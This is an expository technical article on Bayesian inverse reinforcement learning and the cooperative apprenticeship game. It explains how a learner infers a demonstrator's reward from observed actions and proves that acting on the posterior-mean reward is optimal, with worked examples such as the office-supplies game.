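# The learner's best response to a fixed expert policy in apprenticeship learning

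## What problem does the learner face?

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by watching someone who already does it well. Usually a person, the demonstrator, does a job such as driving a car or sorting parts, while a machine, the learner, watches her and later has to do the job alone. Her behaviour reflects her preferences, such as how much she minds arriving late compared with braking hard. The learner sees what she does but is never told her preferences, even though its own work is judged by them.

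Suppose the demonstrator follows a fixed rule, and the learner knows what that rule would make her do under each possible set of preferences. Informally, the learner's best response is to watch the demonstrator and work out how probable each set of preferences is, then, once alone, act as if their probability-weighted average were the truth. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) stated the result in this form, extending a theorem proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007).

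### Rewards, policies and beliefs

Researchers usually model a task that unfolds step by step as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after a given action in a given state), a reward function that scores each step with a number, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) opens with the example of highway driving, which can be modelled this way. A state lists where the cars are, an action is changing lanes or braking, the transition probabilities account for what other drivers may do, and a crash gets a very low reward. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 a step after that.

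A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For example, a driving policy might assign probability 0.7 to braking and 0.3 to pulling out when the car ahead slows. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that earns 1 at every step forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

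Most of the theory grants the learner the general form of the reward function and hides only some numbers in it, the reward parameters θ. The commonest form is a reward linear in features. A feature φ is a measurable aspect of a state, and the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with θ as the weights:

$$R(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \theta_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

Suppose one feature equals 1 when the car is in the middle lane and another equals 1 when it has just hit something, with weights 0.2 and −0.8. A step in the middle lane then has reward 0.2 without a collision and −0.6 with one. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its expected discounted feature totals, which Abbeel and Ng call its feature expectations. With γ = 0.9, a driver who always stays in the middle lane and never crashes has feature expectations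 (10, 0) and a value of 2. A reckless driver with (10, 1) has a value of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. Value is therefore also linear in the weights θ, which will later let us replace a distribution over θ with its average.

The learner does not know θ, so it works with a probability distribution over it, called the prior before any demonstration and the posterior afterwards. Suppose the learner starts out thinking the demonstrator is equally likely to be an impatient or a cautious driver. An impatient driver closes up on the car ahead with probability 0.8, and a cautious driver does so with probability 0.2. The learner then sees the demonstrator close up once. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that a driver of that type would close up, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for impatient and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for cautious. The posterior probability that the demonstrator is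 impatient is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

### Where the problem came from

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In 1998 Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave methods for when the expert's whole policy is available and for the more realistic case of a finite set of recorded trajectories (runs of states and actions). They also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty the field still has.

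Abbeel and Ng brought IRL to apprenticeship. They remarked that although they could drive competently, they did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, with exact weights for following distance, speed, lane choice and everything else a driver trades off. Showing someone how to drive is much easier, but copying a demonstration move for move fails on a highway because the traffic is different each time. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a simpler example of a robot that has learned to turn right at one particular intersection and can fail at intersections the expert never visited. Knowledge of what the expert was trying to achieve carries over better to new situations.

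Abbeel and Ng judged the learner by its performance. It has to do about as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, and it may meet this standard even if the reward it inferred is wrong. The expert has to be trying to maximise some reward, but she doesn't have to succeed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had two flaws. The first is easy to fix. If a person's morning behaviour shows that she wants coffee, IRL will infer this, but the robot shouldn't want coffee for itself. It should aim to maximise her reward, and use what it learns only to work out what that reward is. The second flaw is more fundamental. IRL assumes she is completing the task efficiently, which leaves no room for teaching. She might do better to show the robot where the spare coffee is, even if this delays her own cup. Their solution to both was to model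 the learner and demonstrator as two players in a cooperative game.

### The two-phase game

The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function R that depends on the state, both actions and θ, a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor. The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Only the demonstrator sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, act, and see each other's action. They receive the same reward, calculated with the true θ, and then the next state is drawn.

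The learner is scored by a reward that depends on θ, but it cannot infer θ from that score because, by the formal definition, its policy takes only the history of states and actions as input. Its only evidence about θ is what the demonstrator does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this problem cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Later papers, including *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), also use the name assistance game.

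Apprenticeship learning is a special case of the game, played in two phases. In the learning phase, the demonstrator and the learner take turns acting. In the deployment phase, the learner acts alone and receives no further evidence about θ.

In the formal game, both players know the prior P₀. One referee, whose report the machine-learning conference NIPS (2016) published alongside the paper, found this strange because the demonstrator would seem simply to have her preferences, and suggested reading P₀ as the learner's own prior belief. Shared knowledge of the prior matters if the demonstrator wants to steer what the learner concludes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that, given her policy and a common prior, either player can compute the learner's current belief. When the demonstrator's policy is fixed and takes no account of that belief, she has no use for the prior,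 so the referee's reading does not change the learner's problem. Under that reading, the learner's best response is always best relative to the prior it started with.

### Demonstration by expert

The standard assumption, called demonstration by expert, is that the demonstrator maximises reward on her own turns and ignores what the learner will infer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are not quite consistent in their wording. In their introduction she acts optimally in isolation, "as if no robot exists", but in their formal treatment of apprenticeship she greedily maximises immediate reward on each turn.

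A greedy demonstrator and one who acts optimally in isolation can behave differently. Suppose the demonstrator has two turns, and can earn either 1 now and nothing next time, or nothing now and 5 next time. She takes the 1 if she is greedy, but waits for the 5 if she acts optimally in isolation. A learner who assumed she was greedy and saw her wait would wrongly conclude that the first option was worth nothing to her. Acting optimally in isolation is closer to what IRL methods normally assume, which is that the observed trajectory as a whole maximises the sum of rewards, so it is the safer reading for tasks of many steps. The two readings agree if the demonstrator moves only once and her move does not affect later rewards.

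### Best response to a fixed policy

The best response to a policy is the policy that earns the most reward given the other player's fixed policy. If oncoming drivers always keep to the right, the best response is to keep right too. The resulting pair of policies may not be the best pair available, since everyone keeping left might have been just as good or better.

Holding the demonstrator's policy fixed turns the game into a decision problem for one. Write π^H(a^H | s, θ) for the probability that she takes action a^H in state s when her reward parameters are θ, write a^R for the learner's action, and write T for the transition probabilities of the game. From the learner's side, the chance of moving from s to a next state s′ is

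$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

Because the expert's policy π^H is fixed, the learner can treat her actions as part of the environment, averaging over them according to their probabilities. The learner cannot see θ, which never changes. Each of the expert's actions gives evidence about θ, and π^H determines how strong that evidence is. The learner therefore faces a single-agent problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state, here θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains assistants for a building task, uses this equivalence and credits it to 2020 work by Shah and colleagues.

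The learner must assume some policy for the expert, because an action carries no information by itself. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that the change in the learner's belief depends on the expert's entire policy, including what she would have done had her preferences been different. For example, a driver who takes the slow lane reveals a preference for it only if a driver with other preferences would have gone elsewhere. If everyone takes the slow lane on that stretch of road, the learner finds out nothing about her preferences. If she chooses her lane based on what the learner will infer from it, her policy depends on the learner's interpretation, which in turn depends on her policy. Assuming a fixed policy removes this circularity, but she may do better by departing from that policy once she knows how the learner interprets her actions.

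The learner's problem is simpler when the demonstrator's policy is fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies also reduces to a POMDP, but the decision-maker is a fictitious coordinator who chooses a rule that gives the demonstrator an action for every possible θ. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from for each of the demonstrator's turns. A learner who takes the demonstrator's policy as given chooses only among its own actions.

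An expert with a fixed policy can still respond to the learner. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) contrasts classical IRL, where the learner only observes, with a robot that opens doors in a maze for a person who cannot open them herself. She walks through whichever useful door is open, so the robot's actions change hers. Her policy is still fixed if the rule that maps state and destination to her next move stays the same whatever strategy the robot adopts.

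### The office-supplies example

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the apprenticeship game with a task small enough to solve by hand. The demonstrator needs paperclips and staples, and θ measures how much she prefers the one to the other. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, so a batch of p paperclips and q staples earns

$$R = \theta p + (1-\theta)\, q.$$

At θ = 1 only paperclips matter, at θ = 0 only staples matter, and at θ = 0.5 the expert is indifferent between them. The learner starts with a uniform prior over θ on [0, 1].

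The game has a learning phase and a deployment phase, each lasting one round. In the learning phase, the demonstrator makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while the learner watches, and the learner's action has no effect. In the deployment phase, the learner makes its own batch and the demonstrator's action has no effect. The learner can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, so unlike the demonstrator, it makes more items in total by mixing.

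| | Paperclips only | Some of each | Staples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator makes | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| and both players earn | 2θ | 1 | 2(1 − θ) |
| Learner makes | (90, 0) | (50, 50) | (0, 90) |
| and both players earn | 90θ | 50 | 90(1 − θ) |

The demonstrator makes two items whatever she picks, but the learner makes ten fewer items if it specialises than if it makes 50 of each, so plain imitation can go wrong. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips. The demonstrator would earn 1.04 from two paperclips and 1 from one of each item, so under demonstration by expert she makes two paperclips. A learner that copied her and made only paperclips would earn 46.8, while an even split would earn 50. To choose well, the learner has to estimate θ from the uniform prior and her one choice out of three.

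## How does the learner turn demonstrations into a belief about the reward?

The learner starts with a prior P(θ) over the reward parameters, then sees the demonstrator take actions a₁, …, aₙ in states s₁, …, sₙ. Call this record D. Bayes' rule, which earlier turned one sight of a driver closing up into an 80% belief that she was impatient, works the same way for any record:

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(D \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}.$$

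The denominator is the same for every θ and only makes the posterior probabilities sum to 1. If θ can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum. The demonstrations affect the posterior only through the likelihood P(D | θ), the probability that a demonstrator with parameters θ would have behaved this way. To compute it, the learner needs a model of the demonstrator's policy.

### One factor for each action

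If the demonstrator acts alone while the learner watches, the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

$$P(D \mid \theta) = P(s_1)\,\prod_{t} \pi^H(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \prod_{t} T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The transition probabilities T do not depend on θ. They appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of Bayes' rule, so they cancel. The starting state cancels too if it carries no information about θ. What remains is the prior times one factor for each observed action:

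$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{t} \pi^H(a_t \mid s_t, \theta).$$

This simple form depends on the policy being fixed. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, meaning it doesn't change over time or with earlier events, and that she is trying to earn reward rather than experimenting. Under those assumptions the order of her actions doesn't matter, and the learner only has to count how often she took each action in each state. If she adjusted her tenth action to what the learner seemed to have grasped from the first nine, the tenth factor would depend on all nine, and the learner would need to model that dependence.

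People sometimes break this assumption. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, had ten people teach a robot arm three tasks by physically correcting its motion several times in a row. The robot estimated their rewards more accurately when it treated the corrections as a connected sequence than when it treated each as separate evidence. People often appeared to use one correction to fix mistakes in the previous one. The product rule suits someone who repeats a task from the start better than someone who keeps adjusting the same motion.

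### Perfect and imperfect demonstrators

The simplest model is that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. An action then has probability zero unless it is optimal under θ, and the posterior is the prior restricted to the values of θ that make every observed action optimal. In the office-supplies game, making two paperclips is optimal whenever θ is at least 0.5, so seeing the demonstrator do it turns the uniform prior on [0, 1] into a uniform posterior on [0.5, 1]. But if she makes even one mistake, the true θ gets probability zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

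Ramachandran and Amir allowed for mistakes. Their model uses the optimal Q-value Q*(s, a), which is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator picks actions with higher Q-values exponentially more often:

$$\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*_\theta(s,a')}}.$$

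The parameter β sets how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 she acts at random, so the learner's posterior stays equal to the prior. As β grows, her behavior approaches that of a perfect demonstrator. At any finite β she takes every action with some probability, so a mistake lowers the probability the learner assigns to the true θ but doesn't reduce it to zero.

Suppose that in the office-supplies game θ is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, β = 2, and the learner sees the demonstrator make two paperclips. The demonstrator has one turn, which doesn't affect later rewards, so the Q-value of each choice is its reward.

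| θ | Reward for (2, 0) | Reward for (1, 1) | Reward for (0, 2) | Probability she picks (2, 0) | Posterior probability of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.033 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.805 | 0.69 |

For example, when θ = 0.9, the probability is e^3.6 / (e^3.6 + e^2 + e^0.4) = 36.6 / 45.5 = 0.805. Dividing each probability in the fifth column by the column's total, 1.171, gives the posterior. Its mean is 0.028 × 0.1 + 0.285 × 0.5 + 0.687 × 0.9, or about 0.76. If the learner saw her make two paperclips a second time, it would multiply the posterior by the same three probabilities and renormalize, and the mean would rise to 0.84.

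The learner has to keep the denominator of the Boltzmann formula because, unlike the denominator of Bayes' rule, it depends on θ. It is 45.5 at θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, but only 22.2 at θ = 0.5. A demonstrator who strongly prefers paperclips has a large exponent partly because her rewards are more extreme. A learner that left out the denominator would not correct for this, and would arrive at a mean of 0.81 instead of 0.76.

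### Choosing among whole routes

The Boltzmann model has the demonstrator choose one action at a time. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed instead that she chooses among whole paths. They looked for a probability distribution over paths whose average feature totals match those of the demonstrations. Many distributions do, so they took the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, because it adds no preferences beyond those the data require. If the outcomes of actions are certain, the probability of a path ζ with feature totals f_ζ is

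$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and a path with more reward is exponentially more likely.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the difference between the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models with three equally good routes from A to B. Suppose a driver leaving A can turn right onto a single route, or turn left onto a road that later forks into two. In the Boltzmann model, the left and right turns are equally good, so each gets probability 1/2, and the two routes on the left then get 1/4 each. The maximum-entropy model gives every route 1/3. A learner that used the Boltzmann model and watched drivers spread evenly over the three routes would wrongly conclude that the right-hand route is slightly worse.

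"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares the models on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded by GPS over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the models predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from each trip's origin and destination. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model covered 78.8% of the distance the driver drove, compared with 77.3% under the Boltzmann model and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gap between the two reward-based models is small on this measure but larger in the probabilities, where the maximum-entropy model made the drivers' routes about 2.9 times as likely on (geometric) average. Both models used a single best set of reward weights, so the comparison tests the likelihoods and not the posteriors one could build from them.

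For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues weighted each path by its exponentiated reward times the probability of its transitions, assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this fails when the randomness matters. Suppose a safe road has reward 0, and a shortcut has reward 5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9, an average of −4. The shortcut's paths have total weight 0.1 × e^5 + 0.9 × e^−5 ≈ 14.8, against e^0 = 1 for the safe road. The model therefore predicts that the driver takes the shortcut 94% of the time, as if she could choose its outcome.

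The causal version, which Ziebart also developed, fixes this by measuring only the randomness in her actions, given what she knows when she acts. The resulting policy has the same form as the Boltzmann one, but with "soft" values in place of the optimal ones:

$$Q^{soft}(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^{soft}(s')\right], \qquad V^{soft}(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q^{soft}(s,a)},$$

$$\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta) = e^{Q^{soft}(s,a) - V^{soft}(s)}.$$

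Unlike ordinary Q-values, these use the logarithm of a sum in place of the value of the best next action. In the gamble, the shortcut has weight e^−4 ≈ 0.018 against 1 for the alternative, so the driver takes it less than 2% of the time. In the three-route example, with zero rewards and no discounting, the fork on the left has soft value log 2, so the left turn has weight 2 and the right turn has weight 1. The driver goes left with probability 2/3 and then picks each branch half the time, so each route has probability 1/3. Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal model and the original one agree whenever the transitions and starting state are deterministic.

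Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy demonstrators as variations on demonstration by expert. Each is a fixed policy, so the learner can use it to form a belief about the reward and best respond to that belief. Which model is right depends on how the demonstrator actually behaves. In the office-supplies game, the demonstrator makes a single choice with a certain result, so these noisy models all give the same posterior when the rewards are multiplied by the same β.

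In the path model, a taxi has finitely many sensible routes, but a robot arm can move along a continuum of paths, which makes Z(θ) an integral that nobody can calculate exactly. Hoegerman and Losey compared four ways to handle this. The first three, respectively, ignore Z(θ), average over randomly chosen paths, and use only the best path, which becomes accurate as β grows. The fourth, which they proposed, is Double Metropolis-Hastings. It simulates the path that a person with each candidate θ might have shown and uses it to make the unknown integrals cancel. In three simulated robot tasks, with 100 simulated people giving three demonstrations each, ignoring Z(θ) gave the largest errors in every task, and Double Metropolis-Hastings gave the smallest. They also showed that with a linear reward and weights of fixed length, ignoring Z(θ) is safe only if the feature totals of all possible paths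 lie on a sphere around zero, which will rarely be true in real tasks.

### What the learner believes beforehand

Demonstrations are often few, so the prior can matter a lot. Ramachandran and Amir gave each state its own reward and discussed several priors for it:

- A uniform prior makes every value between −R_max and R_max equally likely, and suits a learner that knows nothing except the limits.
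- A Gaussian prior, with density proportional to e^(−r²/2σ²), suits tasks in which most states have rewards near zero.
- A Laplacian prior, with density proportional to e^(−|r|/b), also favours rewards near zero, but is much more tolerant of a few large ones.

The Gaussian prior favors spread-out rewards more than the Laplacian prior does. For example, suppose one reward function puts 4 on a single state and another puts 1 on each of four states, with zero everywhere else. With σ = 1, the Gaussian density is e^−8 for the first and e^−2 for the second, so the second starts about 400 times as probable. With b = 1, the Laplacian density is e^−4 for both. A learner that expects a single valuable goal would do better with the Laplacian.

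A prior can also encode knowledge about how states relate. Ramachandran and Amir generated adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon. States that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked after the treasure has been collected, often have similar rewards. They used an Ising prior, which links the rewards of neighbouring states, and recovered the true rewards more accurately than with uniform or Gaussian priors. But an informative prior can be wrong. If it gives the true reward zero probability, no number of demonstrations will correct it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and the result is always zero.

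### Each candidate reward needs its own plan

The office-supplies posterior took three lines of arithmetic because there were three values of θ and one decision. In a larger task, computing the likelihood of one candidate reward requires its optimal Q-values, which means solving the whole planning problem for that reward. There are far too many candidates to try them all, since even a nine-state grid with ten possible reward levels per state has a billion reward functions.

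Ramachandran and Amir therefore sampled from the posterior with PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm. It takes a random walk that visits each point in proportion to its probability.

1. Lay a grid over the space of reward functions, pick a random point R on it, and compute the optimal policy π for R.
2. Pick a neighbouring point R̃ at random.
3. Work out how good every action would be under R̃ for someone who follows π afterwards. This only takes the solution of a set of linear equations, because the policy is fixed.
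4. If in some state another action is now better than the one π takes, π is no longer optimal. Update it by policy iteration (repeatedly switching to better actions), starting from the old π, which usually needs only a few steps.
5. Divide the posterior density at R̃ by the density at R. Move to R̃ if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio.
6. Go back to step 2, and average the rewards visited along the way.

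Step 5 uses only a ratio, so the algorithm doesn't need to calculate the denominator of Bayes' rule. In the office-supplies example, a walk at θ = 0.5 would always accept a move to 0.9, since the ratio is 0.805 / 0.333 = 2.4. It would accept the reverse move only 41% of the time. After many moves among the three values, it would spend about 69% of its time at 0.9, matching the posterior probability in the table.

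Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with N states and a uniform prior on rewards between −R_max and R_max, PolicyWalk samples the posterior to within an error ε after O(N² log(1/ε)) steps, provided that R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They argued that the condition on R_max is no real restriction, because the learner can multiply every reward by a constant at the end without changing the optimal policy.

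That argument is weaker than it looks, because rescaling the rewards preserves the optimal policy but changes the Boltzmann likelihood. Dividing every reward by 100 has the same effect on the likelihood as dividing β by 100. With 100 states, R_max = 1/100, γ = 0.9 and β = 2, all Q-values lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The demonstrator then acts almost at random, taking the best action at most e^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as often as the worst one. Raising β to model a competent demonstrator loses the guarantee, because the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially in βN·R_max/(1 − γ). Even with β = 2, the constant hidden in the O notation contains a factor of e^80, or about 10³⁴. The proof also omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, but under the same condition, including it only makes the constant larger. The walk may well converge much sooner than the bound requires, but the theorem is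 not a reason to expect this.

Ramachandran and Amir's experiments are better evidence. They simulated two kinds of imperfect expert on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One stopped learning before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and led to better policies.

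### Sampling values instead of rewards

For years the cost of replanning kept Bayesian methods to small problems, while maximum-entropy methods, which return a single reward function, moved on to simulated robots. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed much of the cost by reversing the calculation. Going from rewards to optimal Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to rewards takes a subtraction:

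$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

If an action has a Q-value of 5, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 4, and γ = 0.9, the reward must be 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4.

The ValueWalk algorithm therefore proposes a set of Q-values, uses them directly in the Boltzmann likelihood, converts them to rewards, and computes the prior probability of those rewards. A correction factor accounts for the change in volume caused by the conversion from Q-values to rewards. Every step is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted. PolicyWalk instead steps to a neighbouring point without using the gradient.

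On a 3×3 grid with 50 demonstrated steps, a statistical test found no difference between the samples from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk, but the methods differed in speed. Successive samples from a random walk resemble each other, so Bajgar and colleagues measured speed as the seconds needed to produce the equivalent of one independent sample. They also ran a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo but still samples rewards.

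| Seconds per independent sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, ValueWalk was about 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. Switching PolicyWalk to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo made it about 13 times as fast, and sampling Q-values instead of rewards gave a further speedup of about 24 times.

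ValueWalk also works with continuous states if a parametric function replaces the table of Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. It came close to expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, a method Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, but took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

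### Fitting the posterior instead of sampling it

AVRIL is fast because it is a variational method, which replaces a long random walk with ordinary optimisation. Variational methods choose a convenient family of distributions, often Gaussians, and adjust the parameters to get as close as possible to the posterior. AVRIL keeps a distribution over rewards but only a single best guess of the Q-values. Because it ties the rewards to that guess, it greatly understates the uncertainty about the rewards.

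*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) puts the distribution on the Q-values instead. Its method, QVIRL, uses a neural network that takes a state and an action and produces a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a list of numbers that determines the Q-value's correlation with others. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged. Demonstrations therefore give information about the differences between Q-values and much less about their level.

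QVIRL is trained to make the demonstrated actions probable while keeping its implied distribution over rewards close to the prior. Computing rewards from Q-values requires the maximum of several Gaussian variables, which is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL uses a 1961 approximation that takes the maximum two variables at a time and treats each intermediate result as Gaussian.

To check how much accuracy these shortcuts lose, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues generated 100 random 8×8 grids, each with five demonstrations of five steps, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals did so 90.1% of the time, ValueWalk's 88.8% and AVRIL's 52.1%. They also scored a policy built from each method's average reward, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal. ValueWalk scored 75.4, QVIRL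 70.8 and AVRIL −22.2. On these grids, QVIRL loses only a little by giving up exact sampling.

QVIRL also runs on much harder problems than ValueWalk can handle. Given 20 expert games each of Pong and Space Invaders, with only the raw screen pixels as input, it had average scores of 19.7 and 701. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior, scored 20.0 and 740. As recently as 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple environments such as small, discrete MDPs. The grid and Atari demonstrations came from simulated experts, not humans, and those experts followed the Boltzmann model that QVIRL assumes. The results therefore show that the inference is accurate when that assumption holds.

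### Reward beliefs for language models

Some work on language models has begun to use a similar calculation, with labelled data rather than demonstrations as evidence. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies it to process reward models, which score the individual steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. It puts a prior on the possible reward functions, updates it on the labelled data, and scores a step by its average reward under the posterior. The exact average is an integral over all reward functions, so the method approximates it with a weighted sum over an ensemble of reward models, each representing one possible reward function. The likelihood is a model of how labels arise, and it plays the role that the demonstrator's policy plays in apprenticeship learning.

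## Why should the learner act on the average reward at deployment?

After the demonstrations, the learner has a posterior over rewards and must do a task alone. Each candidate reward may call for a different policy, but the learner can follow only one, so its best response is the policy with the highest expected value under the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy, called the posterior-mean policy, is optimal for the average reward under the posterior. The learner can therefore average the candidate rewards and solve for one policy instead of scoring every policy against every candidate.

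### The proof

Take any fixed policy π. Write R as a list of numbers, one reward for each state, and write T^π for the table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that π moves the learner from s to s′. The value of each state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

$$V^\pi = R + \gamma\, T^\pi V^\pi.$$

Solving for the value gives

$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} R,$$

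where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in front of R depends on the policy, the transitions and the discount factor, but not on the reward. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for a learner that starts in s. If w(s, π) stands for row s, then

$$V^\pi(s, R) = w(s,\pi)\cdot R.$$

So a policy's value is its visit counts multiplied by the rewards and added up. This is the same fact as the linearity of value in feature expectations, with one feature per state. Now take the average over the posterior. The visit counts are the same whichever candidate reward is true, so they can move outside the average:

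$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(s,R)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[w(s,\pi)\cdot R\right] = w(s,\pi)\cdot \mathbb{E}[R] = V^\pi(s, \mathbb{E}[R]).$$

The left side is what the learner wants to maximise. The right side is the value of the same policy in an ordinary MDP whose reward is the known function E[R]. The two sides are equal for every policy, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other. An MDP always has a single policy that is optimal from every state, so the posterior-mean policy is best wherever the learner starts.

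Ramachandran and Amir let the reward depend only on the state. In the apprenticeship game, the reward also depends on the learner's action, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version of the result a straightforward extension. The same proof works if w counts visits to state-action pairs.

A small example shows the equality at work. Suppose a cleaning robot starts in the kitchen and can either stay there or move to the hall for good. The learner thinks two rewards equally likely. Either the demonstrator likes having the robot around, so that each step in the kitchen earns 5 and each step in the hall earns 0, or she finds it in the way, so that a step in the kitchen earns −5 and a step in the hall earns 1. The average reward is 0 in the kitchen and 0.5 in the hall. With γ = 0.9:

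| | Discounted visits (kitchen, hall) | Value if she likes it there | Value if it is in the way | Average of the two values | Value under the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | (10, 0) | 50 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave at once | (1, 9) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The last two columns agree, as the proof shows they must, and the learner should leave. If the learner averaged the policies rather than the rewards, by picking one of the two rewards at random and following its optimal policy, it would stay half the time and earn only 2.25 on average.

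### What the theorem does and does not promise

If the robot knew the true reward, it would earn 50 in the first case and 4 in the second, or 27 on average. The posterior-mean policy earns 4.5, which is 22.5 less. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this shortfall the Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the learner's belief:

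$$\text{Bayesian regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(R)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(R)\right].$$

Here V*(R) is the value of the optimal policy for R. The first term does not depend on what the learner does, so the policy with the highest expected value also has the lowest Bayesian regret. The posterior-mean policy still has some regret when no single policy is optimal for all the candidate rewards, but no other policy has lower Bayesian regret without more information.

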